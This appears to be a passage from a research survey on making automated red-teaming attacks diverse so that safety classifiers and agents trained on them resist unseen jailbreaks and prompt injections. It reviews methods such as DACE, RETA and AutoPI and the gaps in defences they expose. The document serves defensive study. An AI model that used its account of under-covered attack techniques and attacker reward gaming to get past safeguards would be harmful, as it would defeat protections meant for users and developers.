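This method files each rewrite under the topic and style the program requested, without checking that the rewrite fits them, so a prompt that works in any style can fill many cells with minor changes. To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded rewrites that shared too much wording with the prompt they came from, which removed about 24% of them. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the overlap in wording between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter compares only wording, so the same trick in new words can still pass.

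A full grid can also leave much uncovered within each cell. Samvelyan and colleagues trained the chat model on 1,200 prompts from 12 grids and tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again against the retrained model, the search found successful prompts for 39% of the cells. The 300 test prompts had been written to beat the old model, while the new search could adapt to the retrained one. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes a later version of the search that stores many prompts in each cell. It produced 10,418 distinct prompts against one model, compared with 100 for a method that keeps one per cell. This gives a developer many more examples of each combination but adds no new topics or styles to the grid.

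### Rewards for distance

A developer can avoid a fixed list by rewarding attacks for being unlike earlier ones. Hong and colleagues trained an attacker to maximise the average of

$$R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

Here $R(y)$ is the harmfulness of the target's answer $y$ to attack $x$, $\pi$ is the attacker, and the second term penalises it for moving away from its starting model. The third term rewards randomness. The $B_i$ are two rewards for novelty. One is lower the more sequences of words $x$ shares with earlier attacks. The other uses embeddings, written $\varphi$, and the set $X$ of all attacks so far:

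$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in X} \cos\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(x')\big)$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and smaller otherwise. An attack becomes less novel as the attacker repeats it, so the attacker has a reason to try different ones.

In one experiment, a small attacker model added words to the openings of film reviews so that another small model, GPT-2, would continue them with toxic text. With novelty rewards, the attacker elicited about as many toxic continuations as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its attacks were much more varied. However, Hong and colleagues measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, the same two quantities they had rewarded. The result shows that the attacker learned to do better on these measures, but not that it used more techniques.

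In later experiments at OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues first had a language model produce many different goals, each with its own test of success, so that an attacker could not keep earning its reward by pursuing one easy goal (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, 2024). The attacks scored well on the usual measures of variety, but the researchers noticed that the attacker often relied on a fairly small set of tactics. They therefore had it write several attacks in a row, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded it for succeeding in a different style each time. Their measure of difference focused on style and tactics, because an attacker that switches from fraud to car theft can otherwise look varied while using the same trick.

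Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* how easily an attacker can exploit diversity rewards. They trained attackers for prompt injection and tried four such rewards, some based on wording and some on meaning. Diversity scores rose, but often because the attackers changed capital letters or put irrelevant text in front of an attack that already worked. One should expect this when the diversity reward is added to the success reward. The success reward depends on the part of the text that makes the attack work, while the diversity reward depends on the whole text, so the easiest way to earn both is to keep the working part and vary the rest.

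Measures based on meaning don't solve this, because irrelevant text also changes the embedding. They can also accidentally reward other properties, such as brevity. In Tava's data, even before training, the average distance was about 0.25 between the shortest attacks and 0.20 between the longest, so an attacker rewarded for distance could gain a little just by writing less.

A diversity reward can also destabilise training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, adding one sometimes made the attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar tests, but some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Developers can get variety without measuring it by changing what the attacker has to beat. OpenAI did this by training GPT-Red against many defenders.

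### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, changes the attacker's objective instead of adding a bonus to it. The attacker learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')}$$

If techniques A and B from the earlier example each had only one text, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, a fully trained attacker would use A about 55% of the time and B about 45%. More training would not change these proportions. An attacker that maximised its reward would instead end up using only A.

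GFlowNet attackers do not need anyone to define what makes attacks different, but they treat every distinct text as a separate item. Suppose strategy A has 1,000 working versions, strategy B has 10, and all of them earn the same reward. The attacker would then use A about 99% of the time. It could produce hundreds of distinct attacks and still teach a classifier almost nothing about B. Yu and colleagues, who developed DACE, therefore list GFlowNet attackers among the methods that encourage variety below the level of strategies.

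In theory, the ordinary penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect. The formula for DuoGuard's generator implies that an ideal attacker under this penalty would produce equally rewarded texts in the same proportions as the starting model. But real training reinforces only the attacks it samples, and developers tend to keep the penalty small. Tava gave it a weight of 0.005, and Wen and colleagues removed it because it slowed the attacker's learning.

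### A reward for spreading over strategies

DACE combines the grid with reinforcement learning. Its grid has 12 harmful topics and the ten styles from Rainbow Teaming, which makes 120 cells. The attacker states which cell it is using before it writes an attack, and an archive records how many successful attacks each cell has produced. The method measures their spread by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

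where $p_b$ is the share of the archive in cell $b$. Entropy is 0 when one cell holds everything and reaches its maximum, $\log 120 \approx 4.79$, when all cells hold equal numbers.

The obvious reward for an attack is the amount by which it raises the entropy of the archive, but this shrinks as the archive grows. When the archive already holds $n$ attacks, adding one to cell $b$ changes the entropy by approximately

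$$\Delta H_b \approx \frac{-\log p_b - H(p)}{n+1}$$

The numerator depends on how rare the cell is, while the denominator grows with every attack stored. In an archive with 90 attacks using technique A and 10 using B, one more attack using B raises the entropy by 0.019. With 3,600 and 400, B is just as rare, but the gain is only 0.0005. The reward for success stays the same size, so it soon far outweighs the reward for variety.

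Yu and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that any cell could offer at that moment:

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta H_{b(x)}}{\max_{b}\, \Delta H_b + \varepsilon}\right)$$

$b(x)$ is the cell of attack $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The numerator and denominator shrink together, so an attack in the emptiest cell gets a reward of about 1 at any stage, and an attack in an overcrowded cell gets 0. A failed attack gets half of this reward, which gives the attacker some incentive to explore cells where it doesn't yet succeed.

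DACE's diversity reward helped keep the attacker useful. Yu and colleagues compared DACE's attacker with the one from MAGIC, an earlier method that trains an attacker and a chat model together without a diversity reward. On four chat models that neither attacker had trained against, the untrained attacker succeeded 33% of the time on average. By the end of training, the success rate had fallen to 14% for MAGIC's attacker and risen to 68% for DACE's.

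How much more varied DACE's attacks are than MAGIC's depends on the measure. Over the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacks reached 88% of the cells and MAGIC's reached 46%, but their entropies were nearly the same, at 3.46 and 3.38. Attacks spread evenly over about 32 and 29 cells would have those entropies. DACE's attacker seems to have visited most of the additional cells rarely.

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. In the table, "old attacks" are attacks added to the archive around a third of the way through training and replayed against the final chat model. The last column gives the success rate of disguised harmful prompts from a separate test set.

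| Version | Cells occupied at the end | Old attacks that succeeded | Test prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Without the entropy reward | 34.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| Without replay of old attacks | 99.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| Without the attacker's initial training | 95.0% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

The entropy reward filled the grid and replay prevented forgetting, but neither had both effects. Giving MAGIC's attacker the grid without the reward only reduced the success rate of test prompts against the chat model from 19.8% to 19.3%. The number of occupied cells can also be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. Yu and colleagues normally teach the attacker from examples of each strategy before the main training. Without this step, the attacker still filled 95% of the cells, but the chat model was less robust than MAGIC's, probably because the attacks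 in those cells were weaker.

Each version was trained only once, and the judge for the test prompts, Qwen3Guard, had also supplied the training reward. When Yu and colleagues used other judges, the attack success rate against the full method rose to 25.7%. MAGIC's rate was much higher with WildGuard as the judge, at 46.7%. With GPT-4o it was 26.2%, so DACE's lead almost disappeared on this test. DACE still did better on most of the other tests under both judges. The differences between versions in the table may be less reliable because they are based on Qwen3Guard's verdicts.

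An attacker could game the entropy reward by naming a rare cell and then writing its usual attack. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the attacker's on both topic and style for 94 to 96% of the attacks, and the mismatches were not concentrated in the rare cells. This is fairly good evidence against false labels, but it doesn't rule out attacks that differ in style and exploit the same weakness in the target.

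The reward also gives no credit for attacks outside the grid, which describes only single-message attacks. Yu and colleagues tested attacks spread over several turns. These succeeded on 79% of goals against the final chat model, down from 95% before training, so training across all 120 cells carried over only a little to multi-turn attacks.

### Looking for kinds of attack on no list

Finding a kind of attack that nobody has listed is harder, partly because it is hard to tell when a program has succeeded. In the toxic-comment experiments mentioned earlier, Lal and colleagues avoided this problem by withholding a type they already knew. They gave each method 25 comments, none of that type, and counted a new comment as a success if it fooled the toxicity classifier and a language model judged it to be of the missing type. Neither criterion checks that the comment is still toxic, which the task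 also requires.

Three of the methods gave these results, with ranges over the five missing types:

| Method | Fooled the classifier | Belonged to the missing type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2% |
| Rewriting with a small language model | 35–49% | 5–14% | 0–5% |
| Naming other types of toxicity, then rewriting to fit one | 22–32% | 14–26% | 1–5% |

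In the last method, a large language model listed types of toxicity common in online forums and rewrote each comment to fit one of them. It often just paraphrased the comment or wrote something barely related to it. Using five of the 25 types it listed produced more comments of one missing type, attacks on people's identity, than using all 25 did (26% compared with 20%).

The true rates of discovery may be even lower than those in the table. Each percentage comes from samples of 50 comments, so 5% is two or three comments, and the model that identified the types was right only 76 to 86% of the time. Synonym replacement scored surprisingly well on the second criterion, but swapping words for synonyms is unlikely to turn an insult into a threat, so many of its apparent discoveries were probably labelling errors.

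The test was also easier than real discovery. Lal and colleagues left the missing type out of the 25 comments, but the language model had surely read many threats and insults in training. They could also score the results because they already had a name and labelled examples for the missing type, neither of which exists for a kind of attack that nobody has described.

Today's language models follow instructions much better than those of 2024, so they would probably make fewer of the rewriting mistakes that Lal and colleagues saw. Trained attackers also find approaches on their own. Wen and colleagues' attackers started without any examples of attacks, and separate runs settled on different approaches, including a polite tone in one and a commanding tone in another. Tava's runs also ended with different mixes of techniques. Training several attackers from scratch may therefore be a simple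 way to get more variety than training one. But people had used both tones long before any program found them, and an approach that is new to the attacker may already be in the classifier's training data.

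## How attack diversity changes the robustness that results

Making an attacker produce varied attacks takes extra work. This is worthwhile only if a model trained on those attacks resists unfamiliar ones better than a model trained on the same number of attacks that are similar to one another. A clean test would keep the number of training examples fixed and change only how many techniques they use. With 1,000 examples, a developer could have 500 for each of two techniques or 20 for each of 50. The second set covers more techniques but gives the model less practice with each, so a model trained on it might do better or worse. The attacks in both sets would have to be equally strong, and the test attacks would have to use techniques missing from both.

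Few experiments come close to isolating the effect of attack diversity on a safety classifier. Most also change the number or strength of the attacks, and most train a chat or agent model instead. In DARWIN, one of the better comparisons for classifiers, the classifier resisted held-out attack families much better when the pool of attack strategies grew during training than when the pool stayed fixed.

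### Training against one kind of attack

*HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of what happens without variety. The researchers trained a chat model with seven billion parameters against GCG, a program that repeatedly changes a prompt's tokens to make the model more likely to give a particular compliant answer. GCG needed 20 minutes to write a single prompt, so they kept a pool of 180 prompts and improved a few of them at a time while the model changed. For an attack $x$ with target answer $t$, the model learned to minimise

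$$-\log\big(1 - P_\theta(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log P_\theta(r \mid x)$$

where $r$ is a fixed refusal. The first term is small when the model is unlikely to give the target answer, and the second is small when it is likely to refuse. The researchers regularly restarted a fifth of the pool to add variety, but every attack still came from GCG.

The table gives the attack success rate against this model and against Zephyr 7B, a similar model without the adversarial training.

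| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Trained against GCG |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Harmful request with no disguise | about 66% | 14.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR, in which a language model revises the request | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, which explores many such revisions | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP prompts written against another model | 69.3% | 54.3% |

The success rate fell for every attack, but much less for those unlike GCG. Much of the large improvement on jailbreaks written by people may come from learning to refuse at all, rather than from generalisation. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, and it had complied with about two thirds of undisguised requests. PAIR and TAP probably kept working more because their prompts have an unfamiliar form than because they adapt to the model they attack, since TAP prompts written against another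 model also succeeded more than half the time.

Llama 2 7B Chat, whose developers trained it on several rounds of human-written attacks, showed the reverse pattern. TAP succeeded against it on 9.3% of requests and GCG on 32.5%. The two models differ in many other ways, but each did better against the kind of attack that more closely resembled those in its training. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several dissimilar attacks.

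*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe and colleagues, 2024) looked at attacks that are more alike. When the researchers trained models against GCG with 64 steps of search, models of every size also became more resistant to GCG with 128 steps. But when they trained models against random tokens and tested them against GCG, smaller models gained more than larger ones. The researchers suspect that smaller models detect attacks by simple cues, so training on many prompts with strange endings is enough to help them, while larger models need more sophisticated attacks.

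If that is right, some of the transfer between attacks comes from a shared surface feature, and an attacker who writes fluent text would meet less resistance. In that case, findings about variety in small models also may not hold for large ones. Redwood's classifier may have learned a similar shortcut when it seemed to detect text made with the attack tool.

### RETA's pilot experiment

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, studied attack diversity more directly. Their method, RETA, trains an agent model, rather than a safety classifier, to resist prompt injection. The agent has to ignore planted instructions and still finish the user's task. Most experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on 420 cases for each of five attack families.

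In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added attacks from a trained attacker to a training set of fixed attacks. The attacker was trained with Wen and colleagues' method, which rewards successful attacks, and its attacks clustered on two templates. After training, attacks from one unseen family succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. The researchers concluded that the model had learned narrow filters for the two templates and that training needs to cover distinct strategies.

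This result is weaker evidence than it appears. The 25.7% is the rate before any adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't compare narrow attacks with varied ones. The increase is also only about 21 of the 420 cases. The average success rate across all five families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the average for the other four fell from about 35% to about 17%. Two of those four were the templates on which the generated attacks had clustered, so they resembled the training attacks. The training therefore helped overall but apparently made the model somewhat worse against one family. It also lowered the share of user tasks that the agent completed when not under attack, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

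### A dictionary of techniques

To get more varied attacks, He and colleagues reward the attacker for techniques that differ from those in its earlier attacks. They compare descriptions of the attacks instead of the attacks themselves. A small language model writes a short description of how each attack makes the planted task look legitimate, such as by pretending that the current task is finished or by presenting the planted task as an item on a to-do list. A second program turns each description into an embedding.

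The method then learns a dictionary, a set of 32 basic techniques from which it can approximately rebuild all the accounts. If the columns of $X$ are the embeddings, the dictionary $V$ and the weights $A$ solve

$$\min_{V,A}\; \tfrac12\,\lVert X - VA\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert A\rVert_1$$

with a limit on the length of each column of $V$. The first term measures how badly the dictionary rebuilds the accounts. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This is sparse reconstruction: each attack has to be a mixture of only a few basic techniques. A language model writes a readable description of each technique from the accounts most closely related to it.

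For a new attack with embedding $x$, the method finds a sparse mixture in the same way:

$$\min_z\; \tfrac12\,\lVert x - Vz\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

It takes the basic techniques with the largest weights in $z$ and shows their descriptions to a judge model, which scores how completely they explain the attack, from 1 to 5. The explainability score and the diversity reward are

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{s-1}{4}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{div}} = 1 - \mathrm{ES}$$

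where $s$ is the judge's score. An attack that the dictionary explains completely earns no diversity reward, and one that it cannot explain at all earns the full reward of 1.

Every 50 training steps, the method adds the successful attacks with a score below 0.5 to the archive and learns a new dictionary. A technique therefore earns little reward once the archive contains it. But the agent's training set includes every successful attack, even if it is familiar.

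This reward should be harder to exploit than one based on the attack's wording or embedding, because putting irrelevant text in front of an old attack shouldn't change the description of how it works. But this depends on the model that writes the descriptions, which has only 1.7 billion parameters and could easily describe the same trick in two ways.

### Training with and without the diversity reward

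He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without this reward and divided each run into five phases of 50 steps. For each phase, they trained a fresh agent on that phase's attacks and tested it on a family of attacks that neither run had used. To measure variety, they scored the attacks from both runs against the same reference dictionary, built from the pilot experiment's attacks.

| Attacker's reward | Explainability, first phase | Explainability, last phase | Unseen attacks that succeeded, first phase | Unseen attacks that succeeded, last phase |
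|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20% | 25% |
| Success and diversity | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50% | 20% |

With the diversity reward, the attacks moved away from familiar techniques and the agents trained on them became more robust. Without it, the attacks became more familiar and the agents slightly less robust. Both trends are consistent with the idea that varied attacks improve robustness.

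The attack success rates themselves are less convincing. The diverse run started at about the rate for an untrained agent, so training on its first batch of attacks seems not to have helped against this family. Part of the later improvement may be recovery from that poor start. The diverse run took five phases to reach 20%, which the other run reached in its first. The rates are also all multiples of five percent, which suggests a small test. If the test had 40 cases, as the paper's tests with adaptive attackers did, the final gap between the runs is two cases. He and colleagues also report only one run of each kind.

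They also compared three versions of the training. The adaptive attack in the table is a genetic search, which revises its attacks over up to 200 attempts.

| Training | Unseen fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Attacks from the diverse attacker | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
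| Full method | 2.90% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Attacks from the diverse attacker were much more useful than the fixed ones, but they were also stronger and probably more numerous. No version used a trained attacker without the diversity reward, so the comparison cannot separate variety from strength. (The 4.19% may also be a copying error, because the paper gives exactly the same figure, along with an identical rate of completing tasks under attack, for a different version of the training.)

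The full method also has the agent reason before each action about whether the action follows from the user's request. This reasoning may matter more than the variety of the attacks. When the researchers added it to the pilot experiment's training, apparently with the same narrow set of attacks, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.19%. The agent can compare each action with a request that the attacker cannot change, but a safety classifier has no such reference, because the request itself may be the attack. A classifier therefore probably depends more on the variety of its training attacks.

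Against six adaptive attackers, the full RETA method let through an average of 2.9% of attacks, or 7 of 240. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model on a few fixed styles of attack, let through 12.5%. But these attackers may have been fairly weak. None succeeded against Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3-4B in more than 25% of cases, while *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, cites a study in which adaptive attackers succeeded against Meta-SecAlign at least 95% of the time. Although the studies used different attackers and budgets, RETA's low rates could rise considerably against the stronger attackers.

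Narrow training can look successful for a while. Damianakis and Psounis note that SecAlign, the predecessor of the same defence, was trained on only two simple kinds of attack, and its developers reported that it was robust to stronger, unseen ones. That robustness held against the attacks they tried.

### Whether new attacks reuse old techniques

RETA's dictionary and scoring method come from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on jailbreaks. Dabas and colleagues hypothesised that a new jailbreak usually recombines skills used in earlier ones. A skill is roughly what this field also calls a technique. They tested the hypothesis by checking how well skills from earlier attacks explain later ones. Later attacks often reuse and recombine the earlier strategies, according to He and colleagues' summary of the result.

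According to Damianakis and Psounis, Dabas and colleagues also found that robustness to unseen attacks improves as the training data covers more skills, even when the amount of data stays the same. This is the most direct evidence that variety itself helps, and RETA has no such comparison. The finding comes from attacks on chat models, and a classifier might respond differently.

If the hypothesis is right, coverage is much easier to achieve. RETA's 32 basic techniques can form 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. A developer couldn't collect many examples of every combination but could easily collect examples of every basic technique. The number of techniques left to find would also shrink over time, so old attacks would be a good guide to future ones.

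This requires both that new attacks consist of old techniques and that a defender trained on those techniques resists new combinations of them. The date test addresses only the first requirement. A classifier might recognise a cipher and a fictional framing separately but miss a cipher inside a story, even though that attack could be fully described using a dictionary of known techniques.

The first claim is also hard to test fairly. A dictionary with vague enough entries, such as "misleads the model about the context", can explain almost any attack, and a judge model may accept a loose match. One check would be to give the judge randomly chosen entries and see whether its scores fall. If they don't, a high score means very little. Published attacks are also a biased sample, since researchers read each other's papers and tend to describe their methods in familiar terms. Attackers who don't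 publish may use techniques that the dictionary lacks.

RETA's diverse run is a small test of the hypothesis. The attacker earned a reward for departing from known techniques, yet in the last phase the reference dictionary still explained its attacks with an average score of 0.659, or about 3.6 on the judge's scale of 1 to 5. Either truly new techniques were hard to find, as the hypothesis predicts, or the judge overrated how well the dictionary explained the attacks.

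A steady supply of successful attacks that an up-to-date dictionary cannot explain would count strongly against the hypothesis, as would a dictionary that kept growing without explaining a larger share of later attacks. One exception would not refute a claim about most new attacks, but it could matter more for security than all the attacks the dictionary explains, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. New abilities of AI systems may also make new techniques possible. Even DACE's training on many kinds of single-message attack helped only a little against attacks spread over several turns.

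### When protection against one attack weakens protection against another

Adding a new kind of attack to the training data can also make a model worse at resisting the old kinds. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this must happen in a simple setting. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature and many weak ones:

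$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal N(y\eta,\,1)$$

Here $\eta$ is small, so each weak feature carries little information about the label, but together they carry a lot. One attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$. The other can make changes totaling up to 2, enough to flip the strong feature.

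Suppose the first attacker takes an example labelled $+1$ and lowers every weak feature by $2\eta$, and the second takes an example labelled $-1$ and flips its strong feature. Both examples then have a strong feature that is $+1$ with probability $p_0$ and weak features centred on $-\eta$. They look alike but have different labels, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. The same happens with the labels reversed. Every classifier is therefore wrong at least half the time when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. Separate classifiers can still resist each attack.

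Real image classifiers showed a milder trade-off. On small colour photographs, a model trained only against slight changes to every pixel had 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and a model trained only against larger changes to fewer pixels had 66.2% under its own. A model trained against both had 61.1% when the attacker could choose the better attack for each image, compared with the 66.2% it could have reached without a trade-off. Training on both was still much better than training on one, since the model trained only on slight changes had only 16.4% accuracy against an attacker with that choice.

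Training on several attacks can also produce false robustness. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model against three kinds of change to images of handwritten digits. Two of the attack programs failed because training had obscured the information they used to search. Other programs that didn't need this information reduced the model's accuracy to 52%. A developer who relied on the original attacks would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

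Their last experiment is relevant to the idea that new attacks combine old techniques. They trained models against two kinds of attack, then let the attacker blend a weaker version of each.

| Images and attacks | Accuracy when the attacker picks one attack | Accuracy when the attacker blends them |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, slight changes and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Photographs, slight changes and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
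| Photographs, two kinds of pixel change | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Resistance to two techniques did not guarantee resistance to their combination, and resistance fell most when the techniques were very different. If text attacks behave the same way, developers should train on combinations as well as individual techniques. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) reports that later methods somewhat improved robustness to several kinds of image attack, but that their training was highly unstable.

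The proof doesn't carry over directly to safety classifiers because it requires attackers who disguise both classes, and people seldom try to make harmless text look harmful. For a safety classifier, the more likely drawback of wider coverage is false positives. As the training attacks imitate more kinds of ordinary text, such as stories or medical questions, the classifier has more opportunities to confuse the attacks with what they imitate. DARWIN's and WildJailbreak's training data included harmless lookalikes to limit this.

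### GuardNet's claim about variety and volume

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness depends more on varied training examples and a well-chosen threshold than on model size. GuardNet detects jailbreaks and prompt injections by averaging the scores of three small neural networks, which have about 47 million parameters in total. Its developers describe each version they built, so readers can check the claim.

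Some of the changes support it. When the developers added new sources of data without changing the network, the F1 score on a held-out collection rose from 0.46 to 0.87 (1 is perfect). Stronger measures against overfitting, with the same data, added only 0.048. Later, they removed sources whose licences did not allow commercial use, and the score dropped by about 0.16. Longer training on the remaining data recovered only 0.023.

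Each change in the number of sources also changed the number of examples, and training longer on old data is not equivalent to adding new data. The results therefore show that new sources helped, but not whether their variety or their volume was responsible. But when the developers added four collections chosen for their variety of attacks, the score on their own test fell from 0.87 to 0.74.

That test had only 50 prompts, written by a language model, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that some may resemble attacks in the training data. Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raised the final system's score on the test from 0.77 to 0.92, which is more than most of the changes in data did. This supports the claim's point about thresholds but makes the comparisons between versions hard to trust.

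On 200 prompts from a separate public collection, the final version of GuardNet scored 0.714. About half of these prompts were harmful, judging by the reported error rates, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 0.667, the same as an earlier version of GuardNet. At its best threshold, the final version caught 85% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 53% of the harmless ones. Two general language models with more than seven billion parameters scored 0.828 and 0.807. GuardNet beat some larger detectors and another seven-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't determine the score, but the results don't show that attack variety matters more than size.

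### What developers report from practice

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say that training and testing need varied attacks, although they mostly discuss prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a collection of adaptive attacks to evaluate its Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that it automated the search for vulnerabilities because finding them by hand is slow, especially when the models change quickly. The company also trains Gemini on a broad variety of attacks, because a model trained on handwritten ones may not resist others, as Damianakis and Psounis report.

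Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* reports that training on adversarial data significantly strengthened Gemini 2.5. Google still adds other defences around the model, including classifiers and prompts asking the user to confirm actions. In a separate post about its Workspace products, Google says it looks for new kinds of attack through internal and external programmes and catalogues them.

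Damianakis and Psounis, describing the 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, write that Google DeepMind now rewards its automated attacker for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, but not for new wording. The company had found that a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to attacks that have already worked, much as GPT-Red went into mode collapse against a single defender.

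One of the report's experiments shows how much such a search can miss. With up to 150 attempts per scenario, a general adaptive attacker failed against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios. When the researchers restricted the attacker to one technique, in which planted text imitates the structure of a conversation, it failed in only 36%. The general attacker could also use this technique, so a perfect search would have done at least as well. Training data generated by the general attacker would therefore have contained too few examples of one of the model's most serious weaknesses.

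Google DeepMind has not published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Gemini's improvement comes from the variety of attacks, the number of attacks, or other changes between models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a gap in the training data that became a weakness in the model. Anthropic had trained the model to recognise instructions planted in tool results. Early versions then became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation, as Damianakis and Psounis recount. A developer who tested only tool results would have recorded an improvement. The model may have learned that planted instructions appear in tool results and that text from the user is safe. In RETA's pilot experiment, training on a narrow set of attacks also seems to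 have made the model worse against a different set.

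## Measuring coverage against a list of attack techniques

A developer can look for gaps like the one in Claude's training data by listing the known attack techniques and checking which of them have produced a successful attack. Damianakis and Psounis call the result technique coverage:

$$\text{technique coverage} = \frac{\text{techniques with at least one successful attack}}{\text{techniques on the list}}$$

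Coverage has been measured for prompt injection, but a developer could also measure it for a safety classifier by counting an attack as successful whenever harmful text gets past the classifier. High coverage gives the developer training examples of many techniques, but it also means the target is vulnerable to all of them.

### Why an omitted class can only flatter the defence

A defence is only as strong as its resistance to the technique it handles worst. Suppose a developer groups techniques into classes. Let $R_c$ be the survival rate for class $c$, meaning the share of scenarios in which the defence withstands the best attacker who may use only that class. If $C$ contains all the classes and $S$ contains those that an evaluation tests, then

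$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C} R_c$$

because adding members to a set can lower its minimum but never raise it. Here is an invented example:

| Class | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Encoded text | 95% |
| Role play | 90% |
| Requests split over several messages | 40% |

A developer who tests only encoded text and role play finds a worst survival rate of 90%, but the true worst rate is 40%, for split requests. If the defence had survived 97% of split requests, the worst rate would have been 90% whether or not the developer tested them. Leaving out a class therefore either leaves the worst rate unchanged or makes the defence look better than it is.

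By contrast, a developer can improve an average by testing more classes that the defence already handles well. The average for encoded text and role play is 92.5%, and adding a class with a 97% survival rate raises it to 94%.

Even the worst rate over a complete list is optimistic, because a real attacker can switch between classes. In the example, the three classes succeed in 5%, 10% and 60% of scenarios. If these scenarios don't overlap, an attacker who tries all three classes succeeds in 75% of all scenarios, and the defence holds in only 25%. The inequality also assumes the best possible attacker for each class, while a measured rate depends on the skill of the attacker used in the test.

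Omitting a technique can have a very large effect. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, presenting the same attempted data leak differently raised its success rate against GPT-4o, an older model, from 0% to as much as 100%.

### The PIAtlas list

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injection techniques by which part of the planted text an attacker can change while still requesting the same thing. It names six parts: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how legible it is, the reason it gives for complying, the situation it describes, and the form of response it demands. Each part defines a class, and the six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques (132 in a later version). The list leaves out where the attacker plants the text and what the attacker wants.

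Many standard tests contain few or no attacks from some classes. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the attacks in public test collections, counting a class as present if at least 5% of a collection's attacks used it. Four collections commonly used to evaluate defences for AI agents contained only two to four of the six classes.

People attacking a live defence used a different mix of techniques from those in the test collections. In a sample of 4,000 attacks from a competition against a defended email assistant, 69% made the text harder to read, compared with 5% in the test collections, and 67% used persuasion, compared with 29%. This was only one competition, but it suggests that attackers may turn to the techniques that standard tests cover least.

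### More successes or more techniques

A search that succeeds more often can find fewer kinds of attack. AutoPI, the attack program Damianakis and Psounis built around the list, has two strategies. The broad strategy has a language model write an attack for every sub-technique and then rework the ones that fail. The narrow strategy starts from one strong handwritten attack and keeps reworking it. Each strategy had up to 529 attempts per scenario against the open model Qwen3.6-35B and stopped at the first success.

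He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *ASPIRE*, using a different system for attacking AI agents. One part of the system explores new kinds of attack, while the other confirms and extends attacks that look promising. The researchers ran each part alone and then both together.

| Search | Attack success rate | Kinds of attack that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, narrow | 67.0% of scenarios | 20 of 34 techniques |
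| AutoPI, broad | 42.9% of scenarios | 31 of 34 techniques |
| ASPIRE, exploiting only | 45.5% of tests | 24 unique vulnerabilities |
| ASPIRE, exploring only | 40.0% of tests | 81 unique vulnerabilities |
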